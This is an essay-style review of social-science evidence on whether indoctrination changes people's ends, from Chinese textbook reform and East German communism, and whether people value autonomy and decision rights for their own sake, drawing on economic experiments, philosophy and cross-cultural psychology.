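The Chinese government has openly tried to instill values on a much larger scale. In 2001 its education ministry declared that schooling should, among other things, give students "a correct value system". Between 2004 and 2010 the provinces introduced new politics textbooks for high schools. Each province started with one entering class, so two students there a year apart in school could have studied different books.

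Cantoni, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Curriculum and Ideology*, surveyed nearly 2,000 Peking University undergraduates from schools in 29 provinces. The researchers compared year groups before and after each province switched to new textbooks, using provinces that did not switch at that time to account for nationwide changes. Students who had used the new books trusted government officials more, thought bribery less common and saw China as more democratic. They were also more sceptical of free markets and of unconstrained democracy. These differences were about as large as the effects of the Hajj and persisted one to four years after the students left school.

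Cantoni and colleagues also calculated persuasion rates, which make it easier to compare different kinds of message:

persuasion rate = rise in the share holding a view ÷ share who would not otherwise hold it

If 60% of students would trust local officials anyway, and the textbook raises this to 64%, it has persuaded 4 of the remaining 40, or 10%. The median persuasion rate across all the questions was 8%. An earlier study of the American television channel Fox News estimated a rate of 3–8%.

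Cantoni and colleagues give good reasons to doubt that the students were only repeating what they had learned to say. The students answered privately and used the whole range of answers, and more of them rated their trust in the police at two out of five than at five. The new books also had no effect on trust in banks, charities or people in general, so they had not simply made students more agreeable. A bigger worry is that only 18.6% of the students invited to the online survey answered it. Student recruiters later took a paper version round the dormitories, and 78% of those they asked took part. The effects were in the same direction as in the online survey for eight of the twelve groups of questions.

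Most of the changes were in students' beliefs about questions of fact, such as how common bribery is and whether officials serve the public, even if people dispute the answers. The new books also contained new facts. They use the word "election" 120 times, compared with twice in the old ones, and students who had used the new books were more likely to know that China holds certain local elections. A student who trusts officials more because she now thinks they are honest may want the same kind of government as before.

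Results were weaker on questions that came closer to ends. The government hoped to strengthen students' sense of Chinese identity and their concern for the environment. Their sense of identity did not change significantly, and their views on the environment moved, if anything, away from the government's aim. The new books gave the environment little space, so this result doesn't show that teaching can't change ends. The evidence on behaviour is also mixed. Students who had used the new books were less likely to have invested in stocks or bonds, but their political activity did not differ significantly, perhaps because students have few opportunities for it.

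### Forty-five years under communism

Growing up in East Germany exposed people to far more ideology than a politics course does. The Allies drew the border between East and West in 1945 for reasons unrelated to what Germans wanted, and the two halves reunited in 1990. In *Good bye Lenin (or not?)*, Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln (2006) used a large household survey to see whether people from the two sides still differed in 1997 and 2002.

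Interviewers asked who should be responsible for the financial security of five groups: the unemployed, the sick, families, the old and people who need care. In 1997, East Germans were 14.5 to 17 percentage points more likely than otherwise similar West Germans to answer "only the state" or "mostly the state". Depending on the question, the gap was 21 to 49 points among people born in 1930 or earlier, and 3 to 11 points among those born after 1975, who had spent only their childhood and early teens under communism. In the 1998 election, the successor to the old East German ruling party won about 20% of the vote in the East and 1–2% in the West.

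Self-interest explains some of the gap. The East was poorer after reunification and gained more from redistribution. When Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln accounted for the public money each region received, the gap shrank by about a quarter.

Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln also tested whether beliefs explain the gap between East and West Germans in support for state help. East Germans were 11 points more likely to agree that social conditions determine what is possible in their lives, and people who agree with this tend to favour state help. But among people who gave the same answer on social conditions, the gap was only slightly smaller. Beliefs about luck don't explain the gap either, because people who think success depends on luck are more in favour of state help, and East Germans were less likely to think so.

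Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln conclude that communism changed people's "intrinsic" preferences. They mean something close to ends, what people favour apart from what they stand to gain, and not inborn preferences. But the survey question is about a means. Nearly everyone wants financial security in old age, and the interviewers asked who should provide it. An East German may prefer the state because she has watched state pensions arrive for forty years and knows nothing about private insurers. A single question about social conditions would not detect this reason. Or she may feel that a decent society looks after its old people together, and would object to a private insurer even if it paid the same pension on the same day. She has acquired a new end only in the second case.

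Another explanation they offer is that East Germans were used to state provision. People often come to like a song after hearing it many times, and something similar may happen with institutions. In 1997, even East Germans who had joined the protests of 1989 and 1990 favoured state provision more than West Germans did on four of the five questions. Interviewers identified these protesters later, when they asked East Germans about their lives before reunification. The protesters are unlikely to have fully accepted the party's ideology, so living with state provision may have mattered more than indoctrination.

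Becker, Mergele and Woessmann (2020), in *The Separation and Reunification of Germany*, question the comparison between East and West Germany. They show that the two halves of the country already differed in many ways before the war, and that the fifth of the East's population who fled west before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961 were not a random sample. If the people who left were those who most disliked state control, the East would look more favourable to the state even if communism had changed nobody's mind.

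Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln anticipated part of this objection. They argued that if migration explained the whole gap, each person's views should have stayed the same after reunification, but many East Germans moved towards western views between 1997 and 2002. This shows that their views could change, but not how much of the original gap communism caused. The gap was larger among people who had lived longer under the regime, which is better evidence that communism had an effect.

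### Changes that fade and wants that stay put

Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln estimated that the gap between East and West Germans would close 20 to 40 years after reunification if it kept shrinking at the same rate, but it has shrunk more slowly since. When interviewers repeated the questions in 2017, East Germans were still about ten percentage points more likely to want the state to support the sick. Among people who had answered in all three years, the average gap had not narrowed since 2002. Most of the later narrowing came from younger people replacing older ones.

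Among Germans born in the 1990s, who never lived under communism, those with a parent from the East favoured state provision noticeably more on two of the five questions. Being born in the East made no difference by itself. Fewer than 900 young people answered, so the result is tentative, but it suggests that parents can pass on a value long after the conditions that produced it have gone.

In the Philippines, by contrast, seven and a half hours of teaching raised religious fervour for less than thirty months. The Chinese students had three years of lessons, and the effects lasted into university. Pilgrims typically spent about 40 days in Mecca and Medina, and nobody knows whether their new attitudes lasted beyond the eight months the study covers. Longer exposure may produce more durable change, but four cases that differ in almost every other way aren't enough to show that it does.

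Some wants hardly respond to pressure. Wentworth gives the example of a gay man in a disapproving society who feels ashamed but is still attracted to men. Deliberate attempts to change sexual orientation fit this example. Therapists and religious groups tried for decades, and there is no good evidence that they succeeded. Some of their clients stopped acting on their attraction or stopped calling themselves gay. A researcher who asked these clients only about behaviour or identity would have recorded a changed value, even though the underlying desire was the same.

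### Which changes were changes in ends

The table sorts the main results by the most likely explanation and adds a question or experiment that could help to decide each case.

| Result | Most likely explanation | What would help to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese students trust officials more (Cantoni and colleagues) | Changed beliefs | Show both groups the same record of officials' conduct. Does the difference in trust disappear? |
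| Pilgrims think better of Indonesians and favour more freedom for women (Clingingsmith and colleagues) | Mostly changed beliefs | Tell people who stayed at home what the pilgrims saw. Do their views change as much? |
| Pilgrims fast more and see other religions as equal (Clingingsmith and colleagues) | Undecided | Would they still fast if they thought it earned no reward? |
| Filipino households become more religious for a time (Bryan and colleagues) | Undecided | What do those who later lost their faith still care about? |
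| East Germans want the state to provide security (Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln) | Undecided, but the best candidate for changed ends | Would they still prefer the state if a private insurer guaranteed the same payments? |

None of these results clearly shows a change in ends, mainly because interviewers asked people what they favoured but seldom why. The East German case comes closest. The gap remained after Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln allowed for self-interest and the most obvious difference in belief, and it was still there 27 years after reunification, when East Germans had had plenty of time to learn how private provision works. A sceptic could still say that East Germans trust private insurers less for reasons no survey has measured. To rule that out, researchers would have to ask East and West Germans how reliable they think private insurers are and compare people who give the same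 answer.

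## Whether people want autonomy for its own sake

Surveys seldom reveal why people want to decide for themselves. To find out, economists who study autonomy set up choices in which deciding brings no other benefit, and see whether people will still pay to decide. Philosophers have argued about a related question, whether deciding for yourself is good even when it brings no other benefit. Their arguments can't settle what people want, but they suggest what someone who insists on choosing might value about it.

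### Is anything lost when someone else chooses well?

Suppose the doctor books the hospital that the patient would have picked. Thomas Hurka argued in *Why Value Autonomy?* (1987) that someone in her position still loses something. A patient who picks one hospital out of ten determines where she goes, and also that she doesn't go to the other nine. If her doctor decides, she ends up in the same hospital without having determined either. Hurka calls shaping the world through one's intentions agency, and he thinks it is good in itself. A patient who chooses for herself exercises more of it, even if her hip heals no faster.

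Trivial choices are a problem for this argument. A shopper who rejects forty kinds of toothpaste rules out more options than a student deciding between medicine and law, but she hardly has more control over her life. A defender could reply that only important options count. In that case the number of options matters less than it first seemed, and we need to know what makes an option important.

Joseph Raz argues in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that autonomous people are part authors of their own lives, which requires certain mental abilities, independence and an adequate range of options. He imagines a man trapped in a pit with enough food to survive. The man can decide when to eat and sleep, but nothing that matters, so he isn't autonomous however many decisions he makes. Raz also holds that autonomy makes a life better only when people use it to pursue something worthwhile, and that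 people need it to do well in modern societies, where they are expected to find their own careers and partners. In such societies, he argues, autonomy is part of a good life rather than a means to one. His argument doesn't show that people in other societies would be worse off without it.

When Mill argues that choosing develops judgment, he treats choosing as a means. But in *On Liberty* (1859) he also calls liberty "one of the elements of wellbeing", and he thinks a person who was steered safely through life by others would be worth less as a human being. Robert Nozick later argued that people give their lives meaning by shaping them according to their own plans. All these writers assume that how an outcome comes about can affect how good it is. Someone who thinks only the hip, the pain and the months of recovery matter will think the patient loses nothing when the doctor chooses well.

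In *Is More Choice Better Than Less?* (1982), Gerald Dworkin doubted that having more choices is good in itself. Choosing takes time and effort, and it makes people responsible for things that used to just happen to them. Once parents can test for a genetic condition before birth, other people may blame them for having a child with it. Options can also attract threats. A shop assistant who can open the safe has more to fear from robbers than one who can't. Dworkin accepted that choices are often useful, but he thought it valuable in itself for others to recognise a person as capable of choosing. On this view, a patient has a complaint if her doctor treats her as incompetent, but not merely because she has fewer hospitals to choose from.

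Sarah Conly goes further in *Against Autonomy* (2013). People who want long and healthy lives smoke anyway, and psychologists have catalogued many other ways people misjudge how to get what they want. Conly argues that governments should sometimes remove the option, for instance by banning cigarettes, as long as the ban works, serves people's own long-term ends and does more good than harm. She denies that this is disrespectful, because people are prone to such mistakes. Her case assumes that people choose badly in predictable ways and that the freedom they lose is worth less than what they gain. The second assumption depends partly on how much people care about choosing. If smokers want the choice as an end, a ban takes away something they value even when it saves their lives, and Conly has to subtract that loss from the benefits.

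### Putting a price on a decision right

People who insist on deciding usually expect to decide better than anyone else would, so their insistence is weak evidence that they value deciding for its own sake. In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2013) separated the value people place on the right to decide from the value of the results they expect. By "intrinsic" they mean that people want this right as an end. Their experiment doesn't address whether the want is innate.

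In each of ten rounds, one participant, the "principal", started with the right to run a project and could pass that right to another, the "agent". Whoever held the right picked one of two versions of the project. In most rounds, one version paid the principal more and the other paid the agent more. The holder also chose a number from 0 to 100, called "effort" although it involved no work, which set the percentage chance that the project would succeed. The holder gave up more points for a higher number.

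Bartling and colleagues asked each principal to name the lowest effort from the agent at which she would hand over the right to run the project. If the agent had chosen at least that much effort, the agent took over. Otherwise, the principal kept the right and ran the project at the effort she had chosen for herself. The agent never saw the principal's number, so the principal couldn't use it to make the agent try harder. Her best strategy was to name the effort at which she was indifferent between keeping the right and giving it up. If the study had simply asked principals whether to delegate, their answers would have depended on how much effort each expected from the agent.

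Take an imaginary principal in one of the real games. If she keeps the right, she will choose an effort of 60, which costs her 36 points. She is willing to hand over the right only if the agent also chooses at least 60. At that point she faces these two gambles:

| | Chance of success | Her points if it succeeds | Her points if it fails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She keeps the right | 60% | 220 − 36 = 184 | 100 − 36 = 64 | 136 |
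| The agent takes over | 60% | 190 | 100 | 154 |

Her choice of 60 shows that she is indifferent between the two, although the second pays her more whether or not the project succeeds. A principal who cared only about her average number of points would have delegated at an effort of 40, because delegating is then also worth 136 points.

The second part of the experiment measured what the gambles were worth to the principals when no decision right came with them. Principals put prices on 20 gambles, two from each round. The gambles came in random order, and nobody told the principals that their own earlier decisions had produced them. Each gamble also affected another participant's earnings in the same way as before, so a principal who cared about the agent's payoff could take it into account again.

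A principal's price was the smallest sure payment she would accept instead of the gamble. The computer then drew an offer at random. If the offer was at least as high as her price, she received the offer, and otherwise she played the gamble. Her price affected whether she got the offer but not how large it was, so she had no reason to misstate it. Bartling and colleagues could then calculate what the right was worth to her:

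price of the gamble with control + worth of the decision right = price of the gamble after delegating

Suppose the imaginary principal asks for 125 points in place of the first gamble and 145 in place of the second. The decision right is then worth 20 points to her, or 16% of the first amount.

The real average was close to this. The 69 principals, most of them students in Zurich, priced the delegation gambles 16.7% higher than the control gambles. In an average round, 83% of them put a positive value on the decision right and 16% a negative one. The gap appeared in all ten games. It roughly doubled in points when Bartling and colleagues doubled the payoffs, so people were not just adding a small fixed bonus for being in charge.

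If we compare the gambles' average payouts instead of the prices people named, however, the delegation gambles were better by only 7.1%. This smaller figure is useful because it doesn't depend on the second part of the experiment. It comes from the decisions principals made while they could still keep or give away the right to decide.

Principals valued the right to decide least in the games with the most conflict of interest, although Bartling and colleagues had expected that people might enjoy having power over someone with opposing interests. One possible explanation is that people feel more comfortable making a decision when it also benefits the other person.

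### Pairs who decide together

Buffat, Praxmarer and Sutter (2020), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, repeated the experiment in Cologne with nearly identical instructions. Their individual principals priced the delegation gambles 17.0% higher, almost exactly as in Zurich. The first result is therefore unlikely to have been a fluke, but the replication would share any flaws in the original design.

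Thirty pairs of people also acted as principals. The two members could chat online for as long as they liked but had to agree on every decision. The average gap for the pairs was 17.6%. It was 8.6% in the 21 pairs where neither member reported feeling excluded or giving up on the discussion, and 38.7% in the nine pairs where at least one member did.

The harmonious pairs talked more before deciding. Buffat and colleagues conclude that these pairs care more about results and less about holding the right to decide. If discussion helped people see what their choices would cost them, some of the 17% gap among individuals may reflect confusion rather than a wish to decide. Alternatively, people may get less satisfaction from a decision they share than from one they make alone. The comparison can't separate these explanations because the pairs sorted themselves into the two groups by how they got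 on. With only nine quarrelling pairs, we also can't say much about why their gap was so large.

### Independence, power or self-reliance

Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux (2020), in *On the Roots of the Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, ran three versions of the experiment in France and Japan to find out what principals liked about holding the right. They distinguished three motives: independence (not wanting another person's decision to affect you), power (wanting to decide for other people or affect their earnings), and self-reliance (wanting to carry out your own decision).

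In one version, the agent was a person, as before. In another, a computer program made the agent's decisions, but a person with no say in them received the agent's earnings. In the last version, the principal faced only the program. The table gives the decision right's average value in points, after adjusting for differences such as gender and field of study.

| Who takes over if the principal delegates | Motives that could apply | France | Japan |
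|---|---|---|---|
| A person | Independence, power, self-reliance | 41.3 | 19.3 |
| A program acting for a person | Power, self-reliance | 42.4 | 31.4 |
| A program alone | Self-reliance | 36.5 | 40.9 |

Subtracting the second row from the first gives the value of independence, about −1 point in France and −12 in Japan. Subtracting the third row from the second gives the value of power, about 6 points in France and −9 in Japan. None of these four numbers differs clearly from zero, though there is weak evidence that the Japanese ones are negative. The third row gives the value of self-reliance, which is well above zero in both countries. Ferreira and colleagues had expected all three motives to matter and were surprised that only self-reliance did.

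The program picked its effort at random, so principals might have kept control because they disliked the randomness. Ferreira and colleagues tested this with another 172 principals. In some sessions the program was almost certain to choose a particular effort, and in others it was as unpredictable as before. Principals did not consistently value control more when the program was less predictable.

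The label "self-reliance" is more specific than the experiment justifies, though. Ferreira and colleagues calculated independence and power by subtraction, so any flaw that inflates the gap equally in all three versions cancels out. Such a flaw would remain in self-reliance, which is everything left over when no other person is involved. That could include a wish to carry out one's own decisions, but also pride, habit or a misunderstanding of the task. The evidence on independence is also mixed. Ferreira and colleagues mention an experiment by Neri and Rommeswinkel, with a different design, that found the reverse, with independence mattering and power and freedom of choice not.

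### People who pay not to choose

A simpler design is to offer people options they like equally well, so that they can't want to choose in order to get a better one. Freundt, Herz and Kopp (*Choosing (not) to choose*, 2026) did this online with 1,422 people from around the world.

Participants first made ten choices between two lotteries. One always offered a 75% chance of 1,600 points and a 25% chance of 600. The other offered a 50% chance of 600 points and a 50% chance of a larger prize. A computer raised or lowered the larger prize after most choices until the participant liked both lotteries about equally. Participants then learned that one of these two lotteries would determine their pay. In another ten decisions, they could either pick the lottery themselves, at a price that changed each time, or let an anonymous participant pick it for them. Some prices were negative, so people received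 a bonus for choosing. The other participant earned the same whatever happened.

On average, people would pay 67 points to choose, which is 5% of what the lottery paid on average. But they differed a great deal:

| | Share of participants | Average amount | As a share of the lottery's average payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would pay to choose | 53.8% | 184 points | 14% |
| Would pay nothing either way | 19.1% | 0 | 0 |
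| Would pay to have someone else choose | 27.1% | 119 points | 9% |

These people were giving up real earnings, unlike those in the ten-country hospital survey, but the sums were tiny. Ten points were worth less than a penny, so the average price of choosing was under seven pence. Half the participants would pay 12 points or less, and the average was much higher because some people would pay a lot. When Freundt and colleagues repeated the experiment with higher stakes at a Swiss university, 45.5% of the students would pay to choose, 22.8% would pay not to, and the median student would pay nothing.

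The 5% average is far below the 16.7% from Zurich but closer to the 7.1% that Bartling and colleagues found when they compared average payouts. Freundt and colleagues think their figure is lower because their method removes other motives more thoroughly. It may also be lower because principals in Zurich ran a project and set its chance of success, while online participants only picked one of two lotteries.

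The participants who would pay to avoid choosing are evidence against the view that everyone wants choice as an end. Dworkin's point about responsibility may explain some of them, since a person who picks a losing lottery has only herself to blame. Others may like to leave the choice to chance, and for them letting a stranger choose is much like flipping a coin. Economists have found in other experiments that some people will pay to have a random device choose between lotteries for them.

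Freundt and colleagues therefore ran another version in which the alternative to choosing was a coin toss. The average price fell by half, to 33 points. This suggests that much of what people pay is to stop another person from deciding for them, a motive that Ferreira and colleagues did not detect. Among the 97 people in the coin version whose earlier choices had been most consistent, the average was only 15 points, too small to distinguish from zero. I give the online result more weight here because the task was easier to understand and Ferreira and colleagues had only about 40 to 60 principals in each cell of their table.

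Neither experiment provides much evidence about autonomy in the broad sense of governing one's own life. Someone who pays a stranger to pick her lottery has still decided for herself how the choice will be made, like the busy mother who leaves a hospital decision to her doctor. Picking between two lotteries that you like equally is also close to the decisions that Raz's man makes in his pit. Raz never claimed that such choices matter, so he could accept all these results. The experiments also show only what people do when they have to decide whether to make the choice themselves. Some of those who paid to choose might have been just as content if someone had picked a lottery for them without raising the question.

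### What else the preference could be

All these experiments rest on the inference that if people value making a choice more than its results can explain, they must want to decide for its own sake. That inference is only as reliable as the estimate of how much the results matter to them.

The main worry about the simpler design is that participants still had a favourite lottery. Freundt and colleagues left out 370 people for whom they could not find a point of indifference. For the most consistent half of the remaining participants, they estimate that picking the better lottery was worth less than 1% of its value, while these people would pay 5.6% to choose. Participants who trusted other people less also didn't pay more to choose, though we would expect them to if they feared that a stranger would choose badly.

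In the Zurich design, principals might have ignored risk while playing the game but disliked it when naming prices. The gambles with control usually had a wider spread between good and bad outcomes, so these principals would have named lower prices for them and seemed to value control even if they didn't. Ferreira and colleagues simulated this and found that it could produce part of the gap, but only an implausibly strong dislike of risk would produce all of it. The 7.1% difference in average payouts also counts against this explanation, because principals who ignored risk and placed no value on control would have made the average payouts equal.

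A false sense of control could also explain the results. Gamblers sometimes feel luckier when they throw the dice themselves, and principals might likewise have felt that a project was more likely to succeed in their own hands. Bartling and colleagues tested this by letting participants pay to roll the dice that settled their earnings. They found that 91% of principals would pay nothing, and those who would pay didn't value decision rights more than the others did. In France and Japan, roughly a third of principals would pay for a similar privilege, but their willingness to pay was also unrelated to how much they valued control. Freundt and colleagues did not run such a test, and their design doesn't rule out this explanation. In the first part, participants picked every lottery themselves, so a feeling that their own picks were lucky would have favoured both lotteries equally. That feeling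 would make a difference only once a stranger could pick instead.

Habit is harder to rule out. In ordinary life, people who hand over a task often get careless work, so keeping decisions for themselves is a sensible habit, and principals may have brought it into the laboratory. The principals did not demand more effort from human agents than from the program, which suggests that they weren't guarding against lazy people in particular, but they could still have had a general habit of keeping control. Habit is a less natural explanation for the online results, because participants had to consider a new price in each of ten decisions. But someone can follow a rule such as "always choose for yourself" out of habit, even at a cost.

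The table summarises how well each design deals with these explanations, along with two others.

| Explanation | Bartling and colleagues | Ferreira and colleagues | Freundt and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expecting a better result | Unlikely, if principals understood the task | Unlikely, if principals understood the task | Very unlikely for consistent participants |
| A false sense of control | Unlikely | Unlikely | Open |
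| Habit | Open | Open | Less likely, but open |
| Dislike of another person deciding | Open | No sign of it | Perhaps half of the average |
| Pride or a feeling of competence | Open | Open | Open |

Dislike of another person deciding differs from the other explanations because it may itself be a wish for autonomy, in the sense of independence from others. The most serious rival explanation is pride. Freundt and colleagues suggest that people may keep a decision because doing so supports their image of themselves as capable and in charge. Everyone who kept the right to decide knew they had kept it, so none of these designs separates the choice from the good feeling it may bring. Freundt and colleagues also asked participants how well they thought they could cope with problems, and the answers didn't predict who would pay to choose. This is only weak evidence against pride, because what people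 report about themselves is often a poor guide to what they do when money is at stake.

Even if pride explains why people want to choose, choosing may not be only a means. If the hospital patient insists on choosing because it makes her feel competent, the feeling is her end, and praise from her doctor might do just as well. But she may instead want to be a person who runs her own affairs. Choosing her hospital is part of being such a person, so praise would be no substitute. An experimenter could test for this difference by praising half the participants for their judgment in an earlier task and seeing whether they then pay less to choose than the others.

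## Where the value people place on autonomy comes from

Many people will give up a little money to keep a decision in their own hands. This preference might be innate, or they might have learned it from the people around them. If it is innate, it should appear in countries with very different customs. Two recent studies that looked for it around the world seem to disagree, since one found stark differences between countries and the other found only small ones.

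### Choosing in nine countries and in ten

In the hospital survey by Ferreira and colleagues, two identical patients called Mr Green and Mr Yellow need a minor operation and four days in hospital. Their insurance plans offer different menus of hospitals. The doctors are equally good everywhere, but each hospital has one percentage rating for its other staff and another for comfort. Participants compared 15 pairs of menus and said, for each pair, which patient had more freedom of choice, which hospital was best, and which plan was better all things considered.

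A participant counts as valuing freedom as an end if she thinks menu *A* offers more freedom than menu *B* and rates *A* better overall, even though she thinks the best hospital on *B* is at least as good as the best on *A*.

Suppose Mr Green's plan lets him go only to a hospital rated 80% for staff and 75% for comfort. Mr Yellow's plan lets him go there or to one rated 71% for staff and 89% for comfort. A participant meets all three conditions if she prefers the first hospital but thinks Mr Yellow has more freedom and the better plan. Standard economic theory would count the two plans as equal for her, because she would choose the same hospital under either.

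She might also think that Mr Yellow cares more about comfort than she does. Other pairs remove that reason by adding a hospital that is worse in every way. The table shows how often participants valued freedom as an end in five of the comparisons, counting only answers that met the first two conditions.

| Comparison | Share valuing freedom as an end |
|---|---|
| One hospital, or the same one plus another that some patients might prefer | 69% |
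| Two hospitals, or the same two plus a slightly worse one | 59% |
| Two hospitals, or the same two plus a very bad one | 49% |
| One hospital, or three that are slightly worse | 31% |
| One hospital, or three that are much worse | 18% |

Over all 15 pairs, the share was 48%, and 85% of participants with a relevant case valued freedom as an end at least once. The 85% figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because the average participant had about seven opportunities to give such an answer. Someone who gave it by mistake one time in ten would have a 52% chance of doing so at least once in seven tries.

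The result for the very bad hospital is also hard to interpret. Only 25% of all participants thought the longer menu was better overall, while 28% preferred the shorter one. The published percentages imply that at least a quarter of the 49% in the table are people who said the *shorter* menu both gave more freedom and was the better plan. They may think a patient is freer without such a bad option on the menu, or they may have liked one plan and favoured it on every question. Ferreira and colleagues found much the same results after removing participants who had made obvious mistakes, and they argue that random errors would more often hide a liking for freedom than create the appearance of one. Many people seem to see some good in extra options, though the exact share is uncertain.

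The results varied little between countries as different as Brazil, China, Turkey and the Netherlands. For a participant of average age, education and other characteristics, the predicted number of answers that valued freedom as an end ranged from 2.9 in France to 4.0 in Turkey.

Freundt and Herz studied large samples of the general population in nine countries. They found that a preference for making one's own choices was widespread, but much stronger in some countries than in others. The differences between countries were correlated with power distance (how far people accept an unequal distribution of power) but not with individualism. They also predicted how much managers in each country delegate.

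*Periodic Reporting for period 4*, an earlier account of the project on CORDIS, the European Commission's research website, instead reports a negative correlation, with people in more individualist countries caring less about choosing. With only nine countries, a change of method or one unusual country could easily explain the difference. But neither result fits the familiar idea that individualist cultures teach people to want to choose.

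One explanation for a negative correlation is that people want more choice when they have had little. The CORDIS account suggests something similar, and Freundt and colleagues point out that the value of one more decision may depend on how many a person already makes. A woman whose father and employer decide most things for her might pay a lot to pick her own lottery. What people will pay could then differ between countries even if the underlying desire for choice were the same everywhere. Hierarchy could also reduce what people will pay, if they learn to leave decisions to their superiors.

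The two studies are easier to reconcile than their summaries suggest because they measured different things. The hospital survey varied which hospitals were available, but the patient always made the choice. Freundt and Herz measured whether people want to make a choice themselves. A man could believe that his grandfather should choose the hospital and still prefer a plan with three hospitals to a plan with one.

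Participants in the hospital survey were also judging for strangers, without giving anything up themselves. People in ten countries might agree that patients should have options but differ in how much they want to make their own decisions. Whether the countries' results are "similar" is partly subjective, since the figure for Turkey is 38% higher than the one for France.

### A universal need or a Western ideal

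Psychologists have argued for decades about whether autonomy matters to everyone. *Culture, Personal Autonomy and Individualism* (Chirkov, 2008) discusses their disagreement over the role of autonomy, self-determination and freedom of choice in different cultures. Much of the disagreement comes from treating these three concepts as the same thing.

Edward Deci and Richard Ryan, the founders of self-determination theory, hold that all people need autonomy, along with competence (feeling capable) and relatedness (feeling close to others). They define autonomy as acting willingly, even on an idea that came from someone else.

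The theory is about what people need to thrive, which can differ from what they want. Sailors with scurvy needed vitamin C long before anyone had heard of it. Similarly, autonomy could be a universal need even in a society where nobody values it. Evidence that people do badly without autonomy is therefore only indirect evidence that valuing it is innate. It is still some evidence, because people often come to want whatever reliably makes them feel better.

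Hazel Markus and Shinobu Kitayama made the opposing case in *Culture and the Self* (1991). They argued that Americans tend to think of a person as separate from others, someone whose choices express inner preferences. People in Japan and many other places more often think of a person as part of a web of relationships, and find satisfaction in fitting in and meeting others' expectations. If so, choosing for themselves matters to Americans partly because of how they have learned to think of a person.

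In *Rethinking the Value of Choice* (1999), Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper gave word puzzles to Anglo American, Chinese American and Japanese American children aged seven to nine in San Francisco. One group chose the type of puzzle and the colour of the pen, a second had an experimenter choose for them, and a third was told that their mothers had chosen. The Anglo American children solved the most puzzles, and later spent the most free time on them, when they had chosen for themselves. The Asian American children did best when they thought their mothers had chosen.

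In a second experiment, older children played a mathematics game in which they, their classmates or strangers chose trivial details such as the name of a spaceship. Anglo American children were again most motivated by their own choices. Asian American children were most motivated when their classmates had chosen, but strangers' choices put them off as well. They evidently cared who was choosing for them, and adults do too. According to CORDIS, people are more reluctant to give up a decision to someone who doesn't share their political identity.

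These experiments are strong evidence against the idea that children everywhere work best on tasks they have chosen themselves. They are weaker evidence against Deci and Ryan, who can reply that the Asian American children willingly adopted their mothers' choices. But if the only sign of willingness is that a child works hard, no result could count against their theory. Later researchers therefore measured willingness separately from effort.

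In 2003 Chirkov, Ryan and two colleagues asked 559 people in South Korea, Russia, Turkey and the United States why they followed various customs, some individualist and some collectivist. In all four countries, people who followed customs because they agreed with them reported greater well-being than people who did so under pressure. This supports the idea that acting willingly benefits people everywhere, though contented people may also be more likely to say they act willingly.

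Xue-hua Bao and Shui-fong Lam (2008) combined the two approaches with schoolchildren in Hong Kong. Children who felt close to their mother or teacher were about equally motivated whether they or the adult chose the task. Children who didn't feel close were more motivated when they chose it themselves. But children who studied willingly were more engaged in their schoolwork whether or not they felt close to the adult. Marbell-Pierre and colleagues (2019) found a similar pattern among teenagers in Ghana and the United States. Teenagers whose parents let them choose independently were better adjusted in the United States but not in Ghana, while those whose parents listened to their point of view were better adjusted in both countries.

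Within one country, too, the desire to choose can be almost unrelated to the feeling of acting willingly. Freundt and colleagues gave a questionnaire from self-determination theory to 791 of the people who had put a price on choosing their own lottery. A person who scored one standard deviation higher on it would pay only about 0.01 standard deviations more to choose, which is effectively zero. This may be because the questionnaire measures how autonomous people feel, not how much they want autonomy. A study that uses one measure therefore can't confirm or refute a claim about the other.

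| Sense of autonomy | Main evidence | How much cultures differ |
|---|---|---|
| Having several options | Ferreira and colleagues | Little |
| Making the choice oneself | Freundt and Herz; Iyengar and Lepper | A good deal |
| Independence from others | Markus and Kitayama | A good deal, at least as an ideal |
| Acting willingly | Chirkov and colleagues; Bao and Lam | Little, in its link with well-being |

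Acting willingly is the sense of autonomy that best qualifies as a candidate for a universal need, but it is also the furthest from what people usually mean when they demand autonomy. Someone who insists on choosing her own hospital would hardly be satisfied with learning to accept her doctor's choice gladly.

### Pigeons, babies and hunter-gatherers

A preference that appears in animals, or in babies too young to have absorbed a culture, is more likely to be innate. In *Preference for free choice over forced choice in pigeons* (1980), Charles Catania and Terje Sagvolden let pigeons choose, by pecking, between a situation where several keys would produce grain and one where only a single key would. The pigeons got the same food either way but tended to prefer the one with several keys.

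No one taught these birds to value freedom. The usual evolutionary explanation is that animals that kept their options open ate more reliably, because food sources run out and rivals get in the way. But a pigeon could also learn from experience that a second source of food is useful. Even if the preference is inborn, it resembles the wish for a longer menu in the hospital survey much more than the wish to govern one's own life.

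Babies enjoy making things happen. John Watson and Craig Ramey (1972) hung mobiles over the cots of eight-week-old infants. Some mobiles turned when the baby pressed its head on a pillow, and others moved on their own or stayed still. Babies who controlled their mobile learned to press more often, and their mothers reported a good deal of smiling and cooing. Eight-week-olds have had very little time to learn that control is useful, so pleasure in control probably has an innate basis.

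A baby's control over a mobile is different from autonomy. *Choice freedom*, a review of research on consumers, treats autonomy and personal control as separate processes, and a person can have either without the other. A prisoner who can work the television has some control over his surroundings but little autonomy, while a passenger who has gladly boarded a plane is acting autonomously but has no control over where it goes. At most, babies show that human beings start out with one part of the wish for autonomy.

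Many hunter-gatherers care a great deal about autonomy, which is evidence that it isn't valued only in modern Western societies. People lived by foraging for most of human history. When the anthropologist Richard Lee asked a !Kung man in the Kalahari whether his people had headmen, the man replied that each of them was headman over himself. James Woodburn's *Egalitarian Societies* (1982) describes how Hadza adults in Tanzania can find food, move camp and choose their companions without anyone's permission. Children in many foraging groups also decide for themselves how to spend much of the day.

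Foragers such as the Hadza depend heavily on each other. Hunters are expected to share large animals with the camp, and others will demand a portion if they hold back. So foragers may strongly resist taking orders without holding the American ideal of a self-sufficient individual. This makes it harder to argue that autonomy and individualism emerged together in modern Europe.

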